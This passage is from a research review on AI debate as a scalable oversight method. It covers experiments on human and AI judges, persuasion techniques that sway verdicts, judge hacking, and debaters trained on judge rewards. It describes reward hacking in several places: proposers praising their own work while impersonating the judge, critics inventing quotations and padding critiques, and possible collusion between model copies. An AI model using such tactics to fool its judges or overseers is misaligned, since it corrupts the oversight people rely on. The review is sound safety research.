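There were only five pairings, and the unsuccessful ones lacked both a better critic and a judge who checks, so it's hard to know whether debate needs both. Also, no one assigned the critic to mislead the judge. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so a judge facing a deceptive critic might do much worse.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, although in theory many rounds of debate let a judge settle questions that one round can't. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time.

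### Letting the advisers agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest between debaters with a collaborative discussion. Two language models that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a much weaker model gives the final answer.

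The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. Averaged over all the conditions, the judge was right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with ordinary debate, in which neither model could change its answer. Choosing at random between the two original answers would have been right 50 percent of the time, so ordinary debate did not help these judges choose.

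The simpler method of showing judges independent arguments from both models did nearly as well as collaboration, with judges right 57.0 percent of the time. Another simpler method, always accepting the answer of whichever model was better on those questions, would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, more often than collaboration. Collaboration's advantage over debate averaged 21 points when GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking were the advisers, but only 4 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On the hardest set of questions, judges advised by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 38 percent of the time when the models collaborated and about 57 percent of the time when they gave independent advice.

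The judge had little influence on the result. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases the researchers counted. The method's accuracy therefore depends on whether the advisers persuade each other of the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, but debate is meant to help a judge who can't assume that. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

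### Which differences in design explain the results

| Source | Question | Judge | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both studies | Long texts | People | No arguments | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories, human debaters | People | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories, GPT-4 debaters | People | Consultancy | No difference |
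| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | People | Consultancy | 88% against 78% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, code, logic and images | Language models | Unaided answer | No consistent gain without hidden information |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims, with sources for debaters | People | Consultancy | 70.1% against 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known technologies | People | Their own first answer | 57.6% against 41.3% |
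| Carro and colleagues | Little-known technologies | Language models | Their own first answer | Mixed |
| Elasky and colleagues | Code and logic, fully visible | Language models | Adviser defending its own answer | Gain in 3 of 5 pairings |
| Jiang and colleagues | Difficult questions, fully visible | Weak language models | Resolving disagreement together | 49.2% against 62.1% |

Human judges were most accurate after debates in which the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. They were less accurate on claims about COVID-19 and little-known technologies. When language models judged problems they could see in full, debate helped only sometimes. The experiments with stories are still relevant, because a person supervising an AI system may well lack documents that the system has read. But they don't show that debate can help a judge who has all the documents and doesn't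 understand them.

The measured benefit of debate also depends on what it is compared with. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with a single adviser and with two advisers who argue for different answers without replying to each other. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7 percent of the time after debates, 62.0 percent with two advisers and 56.7 percent with one. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5, 82.2 and 73.5 percent. Debate beat a single adviser by nine percentage points in both cases, but most of that advantage came from hearing a case for each answer rather than from the debaters' replies to each other.

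Judges in the same experiments were as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Elasky and colleagues also found little value in later rounds, so Parrish and colleagues' debates probably didn't fail because they were short. Differences in debater skill and in the use of verified quotations are more likely reasons, although Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Skill could also explain why debate had no advantage with GPT-4 in 2023 but a ten-point advantage a few months later with GPT-4 Turbo, which had 16 attempts at each argument.

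None of these studies had people judge long chains of reasoning that they could read in full but not easily check. Barnes and colleagues came closer in 2019 with physics problems, for which dishonest debaters could often build arguments whose flaws nobody could find.

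## How wording and speaking order sway judges when the facts stay the same

A debater may win by having better evidence or just by presenting it better. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two by rewriting one side's speeches while keeping the facts of the case the same.

### The same detective story, argued differently

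The researchers chose four detective stories with known solutions and had language models write a debate about each. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Each side described the scene, argued its case and then answered the other. Both had to keep to the facts of the story.

The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

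- anchoring, which places chosen information early so that judges weigh later evidence against it
- fallacies, such as generalising from too few examples or pretending there are only two possibilities
- jargon, meaning technical or legal-sounding language that adds no information
- length, which makes the speeches longer and adds one more supporting reason

They applied each technique to the side accusing the culprit and, separately, to the side accusing the innocent suspect, making two versions each time. Including the four originals, this gave 68 debates. The 369 judges hadn't read the stories. Each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

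Rewriting a side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between a side's win rate when its own speeches were rewritten and its win rate when its opponent's were.

| Technique | Shift towards the rewritten side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
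| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, since at most 80 people judged each one. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of rewriting can sway people, but it doesn't show which technique works best.

### Why the average needs care

Liu and colleagues tested the debates on six language models before showing them to people. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise tried again. The 8.6 points therefore apply to rewrites that had already swayed at least one model, and a debater who simply added jargon would probably gain less. But a system trained to win would also keep whatever worked, and it could learn directly from human verdicts.

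The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so they didn't respond to the rewritten ones. If one side used a fallacy, nobody pointed it out. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 8.6 points the opponent would have won back by replying to the rewritten speech.

The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so they differed in more than wording. Their effect could be a small example of the link Hackenburg and colleagues found between claim density and persuasion. There were also only four stories, so the shift might be quite different on other mysteries, let alone on scientific questions. The interval doesn't account for this, because the statistical model doesn't distinguish between verdicts from different stories.

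After giving their verdicts, 88 people, or 30 percent of those asked about a rewritten debate, correctly identified the rewritten side. They had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Noticing a technique may protect people from it, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased. It is also unclear why, among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time and the others 46 percent. Physical evidence may simply be what solves these particular stories.

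### Why it matters even if both sides can do it

The techniques helped whichever side used them, but their effects wouldn't cancel out, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge who considers only the evidence would be right in 70 of 100 debates. When somebody uses a technique, presentation alone decides 20 of the debates, and the judge decides the other 80 on the evidence as before.

| Who uses the technique | Right on the evidence | Right because of presentation | Total right |
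|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 70 of 100 | | 70 |
| Both sides, equally well | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 66 |
| Only the honest side | 56 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 76 |
| Only the dishonest side | 56 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 56 |

When both sides use the technique, it adds noise by turning the 20 debates into coin tosses, and the judge's accuracy falls from 70 to 66 percent. When only the dishonest side uses it, it biases the judge towards the wrong answer, and accuracy falls to 56 percent. When only the honest side uses it, accuracy rises to 76 percent. Liu and colleagues measured the shift as half the difference between these last two figures, which is 10 points in this example. Their result of 8.6 points would mean that presentation decided about 17 verdicts in 100.

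Adding judges can average out noise, but it increases the errors caused by a large bias. If presentation decided 40 debates instead of 20, and only the dishonest side used it, each judge would be right 42 percent of the time. A majority vote among many such judges would be wrong more often than a single judge.

Some debating techniques are more useful to a liar than to an honest debater, even though two copies of one AI system, both trained to win, might learn the same ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 24 debates that its strongest AI judge got wrong. Twelve were about questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that suited the wrong answer. An honest debater has no use for that technique and can only try to explain what the question means.

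The other 12 debates were about logic puzzles, and 11 of the mistakes came from the judge's own faulty logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the dishonest argument, but the judge didn't use this information.

### Speaking first and speaking last

In the detective experiment, judges were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when that accuser spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63 percent and 59 percent of the time, respectively. Speaking order may not explain this large advantage, because Liu and colleagues never reversed the order within a story. The culprit's accuser always opened in two stories, and the innocent suspect's accuser always opened in the other two, so the suspects accused first may have looked guiltier regardless of order.

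If about equal numbers of people judged each pair of stories, their overall accuracy was about 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

An AI judge showed the opposite preference, favouring the second speaker, in experiments by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four language models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated each other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. In *sequential* debates, the second speaker in each round read the first speaker's argument before replying, and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, of which an unbiased judge would give the second speaker about 145 and seldom more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was GPT-o3 against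 Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest debater against the weakest.

The second speaker's advantage may come from the extra chance to reply, from the judge's preference for whatever it read last, or from both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also favoured the last speaker in earlier experiments by Liu, Liu and He. But always marking down the last speaker would be a mistake if human judges favour the first.

### Choosing a position to suit the judge

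Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates covered 145 questions with no agreed right answer, many of them moral dilemmas. The researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question if rewording it changed a model's answer. They call this a relatively weak way to measure beliefs, and it shows only that a model answers consistently.

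Before a debate, researchers gave a model a description of the judge and had it choose which position to defend. They wrote each description to conflict with the model's belief. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution was told that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the position the judge seemed likely to prefer. Without a description, they rarely departed from their earlier answers.

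Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they were the judge's only adviser, while the two GPT models switched more often when they debated an opponent.

The real judge didn't have the personality described, because the researchers had told it to be objective. So the experiment shows that models try to suit a judge, but not that doing so wins debates. It may also exaggerate the second speaker's advantage. If the model that chose its position also spoke first, it would often have been arguing against its own belief to please the imaginary judge.

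All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. When different models debated the same question with simultaneous turns, the judge chose the same position 84.5 percent of the time, so its own opinion probably decided many of the debates. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would win more often when defending those beliefs, even if they argued no better. The debaters did agree with each other on some principles, such as putting the law above a promise.

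The quality ratings fit this second explanation. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which. It more often picked the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that they may be more elaborate because lying takes effort, as it does for people, though they doubt that the comparison carries over to AI systems. Another possible explanation is that an unpopular position needs more defending.

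A debater who can choose a side may gain more from knowing the judge than from arguing well. With a judge like this one, a debater would win about 85 percent of the time by always taking the judge's usual side, and about 15 percent by always taking the other. Someone trying to predict which position an AI debater will take should consider what information it has about the judge as well as its own opinions.

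The original proposal for AI debate lets both systems give the same answer. If both chose the answer the judge already favoured, neither would argue against it, even if it were wrong. Assigning opposing sides prevents this, but a debater can still choose arguments to suit the judge.

### When a dishonest debater can look for the judge's mistakes

A judge's errors do more damage if a debater can seek them out. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. A recursive debate keeps splitting a claim into smaller ones, as in the example about counting primes. Carro and colleagues summarise the paper's argument in their 2026 study of human and AI judges.

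An error is systematic if the judge would repeat it when asked the same question again. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving explains that in the theory of debate, random errors can be dealt with by asking the human judge enough times. If a judge is right 70 percent of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of 25 answers will be right about 98 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't correct a systematic error, because the judge will give the same wrong answer all 25 times, so the theory also assumes that the judge makes "not too many errors in unknown places".

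Suppose a debate can end on any of 100 small claims, and the judge is wrong about three of them. The judge is right about 97 percent of claims picked at random, but a dishonest debater who knows the three and can base any false case on one of them would win every time.

Suppose three jurors who vote separately replace the judge, and each is wrong about three claims scattered at random. There is about a 76 percent chance that no two jurors are wrong about the same claim, in which case the dishonest debater can't win this way. If all the jurors are wrong about the same three claims, a jury of any size is no better than a single judge.

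This protection depends on how many claims the debater can choose from. If there are 10,000 possible claims and each juror is wrong about 300 of them, a majority would be wrong about roughly 26, and the debater needs only one. Voudouris and colleagues therefore think it crucial to test juries on the worst claims a debater could steer them to, not just typical ones. The panel experiments by Carro and colleagues didn't do this, because the debaters had to defend fixed statements and couldn't search for the jurors' weaknesses.

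Real jurors' mistakes are also unlikely to be random, because people share many beliefs and may judge arguments by whether they fit those beliefs. People may also rely on the AI system for whatever they don't know. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed research that had seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight method. They suggest that the benefits appeared partly because people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the language model on the rest. A judge who does this has little protection against a persuasive presentation on the questions where oversight is most needed.

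### Changes to the debate

Speaking order is the easiest of these problems to fix. Researchers can have both debaters write each round's speeches at the same time, then show them to the judge in both orders and combine the verdicts. This cancels any advantage from being read first or last. It doesn't work for sequential debates, because swapping the order would put a reply before the argument it answers.

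But cancelling the advantage won't make the judge more accurate on average. If the order caused the difference between 63 and 41 percent accuracy in the detective experiment, showing each debate in both orders would average out to about 52 percent. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns and swapped the order in their 2026 experiments, and some AI judges still became less accurate after reading debates.

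Simultaneous turns also leave everything in the final round unanswered, so a debater could save a false claim until then. WUDC's ban on new arguments in each side's last speech would help, and Liu and colleagues similarly banned new evidence in rebuttals.

Checking quotations doesn't stop debaters from choosing them selectively. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges got 161 of 953 verdicts wrong. In 26 percent of the mistakes after debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, compared with 5 percent after consultancy. In another 25 percent, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. Quotation checks would probably have done little to counter the techniques in the detective experiment, since the debaters there already had to keep to the story.

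Length limits directly address the technique with the largest estimated effect, and developers can also impose them during training. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead over coached debaters. But length limits don't prevent jargon or fallacies, and they may even hurt the honest side if a false claim takes one sentence to make and five to refute.

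### Changes to the judge

Researchers can also give judges stricter instructions. The AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with feedback from AI systems, must ignore persuasive language when it assesses mathematical solutions and reject any solution that relies on an advanced theorem without proving it. The second instruction is easier to follow because the judge can check whether the proof is there, but it will also lead the judge to reject some correct solutions.

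Liu and colleagues suggest that human judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before deciding. Similar checklists have made court verdicts more consistent, but consistent judges can still share a bias. The researchers say their idea needs testing in AI debates.

Another option is to use only the verdicts that judges are sure of. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that human judges were right 61.3 percent of the time after debates, and 74.0 percent of the time when they were at least 75 percent confident. Raising the threshold to 85 percent improved accuracy by only one more point and left just 27.6 percent of the verdicts. Confidence would be a reasonable way to decide which answers need a second look, but a quarter of even the most confident verdicts were wrong. Relying on it also gives debaters a reason to make the judge feel certain.

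Voting made Carro and colleagues' panels of people more accurate, but it has helped AI judges less. *SLMJury* (2026) tests how well five language models judge whether answers are correct. The best single model was right 89.55 percent of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-model juries 89.61 percent. The top models shared most of their mistakes. When the models debated the answers among themselves, they were less accurate than the best single member.

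A different way of combining scores can protect a panel from a few bad judges. *RoPoLL* proves that a single corrupted judge can distort a panel's average score without limit. For example, if five judges give scores of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100, the average is 24 but the median is still 5. The paper's method is also much less sensitive to extreme scores than the average is, and can tolerate up to half the panel being corrupted. But no way of combining scores will correct a mistake that nearly all the judges make.

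A developer could instead look for judges whose mistakes don't overlap. But according to *SLMJury*, this requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, and nobody knows that when the judges are in use.

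## What AI debaters learn when a judge's verdict is their reward

In most oversight experiments, the AI debaters don't learn from one debate to the next. A developer who relied on debate for oversight would train them on the judge's verdicts. They could then learn to routinely exploit a weakness in the judge that they would otherwise rarely hit on by chance.

### How a verdict changes a debater

Researchers at Google DeepMind used the following steps in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study from August 2026:

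1. A language model, the *proposer*, writes a solution to a problem.
2. A *critic* reads the solution and attacks it. The critic is the same model with different instructions.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads everything and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic gets the rest. If the proposer wins six of the eight votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
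5. A training program adjusts the model, in both roles, so that it becomes more likely to write whatever earned a high reward. The judge never changes.

To find out what earns a high reward, the program picks one turn of the debate, has the model write several versions of it, and plays each version through to a verdict. After training, the developers keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate.

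Training a model on a judge's verdicts directly tests whether debaters converge on the logically strongest arguments. Nobody tells the model which arguments are sound, so with enough training it will argue in whatever way wins with this judge, just as optimal play in game theory depends on the judge's preferences. If the problems have known answers, researchers can check whether the winning way of arguing also leads to them. The test is weaker evidence about whether different debaters would converge independently, because one model plays both debaters, who therefore start with the same habits.

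Sometimes the reward rises while the answers get worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and judge hacking is one form of it.

### Early attempts with hidden stories

Anthropic's 2023 progress report describes training debaters based on its Claude 2 model. They argued about passages from QuALITY that the judge couldn't see, and each wrote a single statement without reading its opponent's. The judge scored both answers, and each debater's reward was its own answer's score minus its opponent's.

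Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, but judges weren't clearly more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. Accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent when Anthropic also trained the judge by showing it right answers from a set of 1,586 practice questions. A judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent on the test questions, so the first judge must have become better at assessing arguments. Anthropic hadn't yet tested whether this skill would transfer to another kind of task, where nobody could supply the right answers.

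*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also used hidden stories. The debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged. The debater wrote two versions of each speech, and training taught it to favour the one that made the judge more confident in its side. After training, it won 67 percent of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. A consultant with similar training also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

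With training, the debater came to quote almost twice as much from the story. The consultant came to quote 70 percent less, although this drop was barely significant, and 98 percent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The researchers also tested a second judge, GPT-4o, with no special training. The versions of the debater that did well with the first judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. Debaters had therefore learned something more general than how to exploit one judge's quirks. But both judges are OpenAI models and may share many biases.

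### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

The DeepMind researchers hid nothing from the judge. Their problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as judge. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7 percent of the test problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

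For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the true answers. In the other runs, they used the true answers only for measurement.

They measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. If a judge approves *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right answers and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a*+*b*)(*a*+*c*)(*d*+*b*)(*d*+*c*)). A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Invented figures for 100 solutions, 75 of them right, show why the coefficient is more informative than plain accuracy.

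| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong answers approved | 5 | 23 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20 | 2 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 76% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.73 | 0.17 |

Once hacked, the judge approves nearly every solution. It is still right 76 percent of the time because most solutions are correct, but its verdicts now barely help tell good solutions from bad ones.

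Similarly, without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. The judge's correlation with the truth also fell steadily. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy reached 74.7 percent and held there. The proposer that learned from true answers peaked at 77.3 percent.

Debate therefore gained 2.11 points (74.74 − 72.63) out of a possible 4.67 (77.30 − 72.63), recovering about 45 percent of the gap.

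That percentage is uncertain because the researchers had only one run trained on true answers, while they pooled four runs with a critic and three without. If that single run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37 percent of the gap, and if one point lower, 57 percent. They estimate a 99.87 percent chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

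The researchers think it matters more that accuracy held up after the peak, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and may train well past that point. But the comparison isn't quite even. The researchers made each adjustment to the model a quarter of the size to keep debate training stable, and only half of the training went into the proposer's role. A proposer that learns more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses.

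### What the proposer and critic learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to praise its own work in comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. It did this about 90 percent of the time when training was 30 percent complete, and almost always by the time training was 60 percent complete.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come next, which gives 128 orders. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon. The judge approved the proposer's solution, which also claimed that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob was the name for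 the critic and this run had no critic.

With a real critic, the proposer did not pick up this habit, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned two main strategies. The first was to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. In one debate, the proposer claimed a minimum that no permitted numbers could produce, and the critic explained why in fewer than 100 words. The second was to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

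The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but later it rarely conceded anything, because objecting earned more reward. A critic told to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way. The researchers also told a proposer to give wrong answers, and training overrode that instruction too. Knowing what the judge rewards is therefore more useful for predicting what a trained debater will argue than knowing what its developers told it to do.

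The researchers also tested each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the proposer after about 40 percent. They saw no clear sign of the endless cycles that can occur in games with no stable pair of choices. The players settled on a mixture of sound objections, quibbles and shortcuts.

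Methods of persuasion may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers earned much less reward on new problems than on its training problems. The gap was smaller for the model that learned from the judge's verdicts. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of problems, so a trick that works on one will work on many, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, debaters could settle on tricks faster than on good arguments.

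### Critics that win by writing more

All these results depend on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every round, because the judge favoured long critiques. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Human judges may be vulnerable to the same tactic, since longer speeches appeared to sway people in the detective-story experiment.

The researchers responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits prevented the collapse, and peak accuracy was similar across them. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

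In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. They would accept a critic that lies, since they keep only the proposer's answer. But many of the tactics they found were silly, such as demanding in capital letters that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They worry that a limit strict enough to control such a critic may also leave it too little room to explain a subtle error, and the judge may then approve a wrong solution.

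A word limit also corrects only a weakness the developer has noticed. This weakness was easy to notice even without an answer key, because a critic that wins almost every round must be defeating many correct solutions. A trick that worked in one debate out of ten would be much harder to detect.

The limit didn't prevent bluffing in another experiment, where the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its responses under 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from later speeches, perhaps because their critics weren't trained to win and made fewer false claims for the proposer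 to correct.

Teaching a critic to be helpful is harder than teaching it to object. A critic trained as a judge on true answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When its reward instead depended on leading the real judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect this was because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

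### Better answers despite a less reliable judge

Judge hacking doesn't always harm the proposer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses an experiment from around the same time in which another team trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on easier mathematics problems. The critic learned to win with spurious objections, yet the proposer's accuracy rose. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and condemn it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

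Accuracy can still rise because the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 20 percent of right solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. The judge rejects most right solutions, but a right solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. If the critic's objections became equally effective against right and wrong solutions, the proposer would learn nothing useful from the rewards.

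The DeepMind researchers think the other team's problems were too easy. The proposer and the judge were both close to their best at the start, so the verdicts had little room to improve.

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment asked in 2026 whether the critic needs to improve at all. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker model scored the resulting debates. They then imitated training, without training any models, by calculating what would happen if the proposer always used the highest-scoring of, say, ten solutions.

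On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of a random one, barely changed the proposer's accuracy. Replies from the proposer helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

This is weak evidence against training the critic. The study covered only 28 problems, at about $500 each for the debaters alone, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. Choosing among ten attempts also can't reveal tricks that the model rarely tries, whereas training can gradually make them more common. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. A proposer that faces the same critic throughout a long training run may learn how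 to get past it.

### Which of the judge's mistakes matter most

A judge can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. Elasky and colleagues consider the first mistake worse for training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns rewards, while the second only withholds a reward. The DeepMind researchers add that if a model keeps earning rewards by, for example, altering the tests meant to check its code, it may start to ignore users' intentions in other tasks too.

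In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped, judges approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than when the proposer defended its answer unopposed, and they rejected about as many right answers. Without a critic, a proposer's defence tended to make judges more willing to approve right and wrong answers alike.

The benefit partly depended on the judge's instructions. In one pairing, simpler instructions cut the gain in the overall score from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because with them the judge did better even without a critic.

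In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added competition mathematics and scored judges the same way as before, from 0 to 1.

| Proposer and judge | Solution only | Solution and self-defence | Solution and critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

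The critic looks useful in all three rows compared with self-defence, but it helped in only one row compared with showing the judge just the solution, which is how DeepMind trained its proposer without a critic.

Judges also relied heavily on the critic's conclusion. In three pairings, the share of relevant answers that judges identified (their recall) was between 0.78 and 0.90 when the critic was right and between 0.47 and 0.56 when it was wrong. Some of this drop may be because the questions a good critic gets wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues think judges were probably often just accepting a better critic's verdict without scrutinizing it.

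One researcher objected in the comments that this isn't adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer. The objection matters for training, where DeepMind's critic also conceded often at first but soon stopped. If a judge kept accepting whatever that critic said, it would reject nearly every right answer.

### Questions without an answer key

A judge of competition mathematics can often work out the answer alone, as DeepMind's judge did for two-thirds of the problems, and so catch a false objection. A judge deciding whether a city should make its buses free can't calculate the answer. Quibbles might also earn more reward in a debate like that, because people can argue indefinitely about what counts as a fair cost or a good bus service, while a mathematics problem usually has one intended meaning.

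Checking answers against a key can miss poor reasoning. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pilot debates on mathematics, the critic endorsed a wrong total of 300 sweets as logically sound. In another, the critic accepted an unproved claim on which the whole solution rested, but the debate would be marked a success using an answer key because the final answer was right. The DeepMind researchers also checked only final answers, so their figures don't show how often the proposer reasoned well.

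They suggest studying less clear-cut tasks by training a small model with a small judge and using a more powerful judge in place of an answer key. This would show when the two judges begin to disagree, but not whether the more powerful judge is right.

The method also depends on both players trying to win. If a model already had its own goals, two copies of it could cooperate to fool the judge. The DeepMind researchers expect to avoid this by starting with models that don't yet collude and rewarding each for defeating the other.

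They expect a program to supply the verdicts, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than anyone could read in time. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. The debaters would adapt to the program's weaknesses, and nobody knows how well the tactics they learned would work on people. A person would probably notice a proposer that impersonated the judge, but might well believe an invented quotation.

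None of these studies trained debaters on human verdicts or tested whether trained debaters make human judges more accurate. Researchers could show people debates from the beginning and end of a training run, on questions with known answers. If people judged the later debates less accurately while the AI judge stayed reliable, the debaters would have learned arguments that mislead people.
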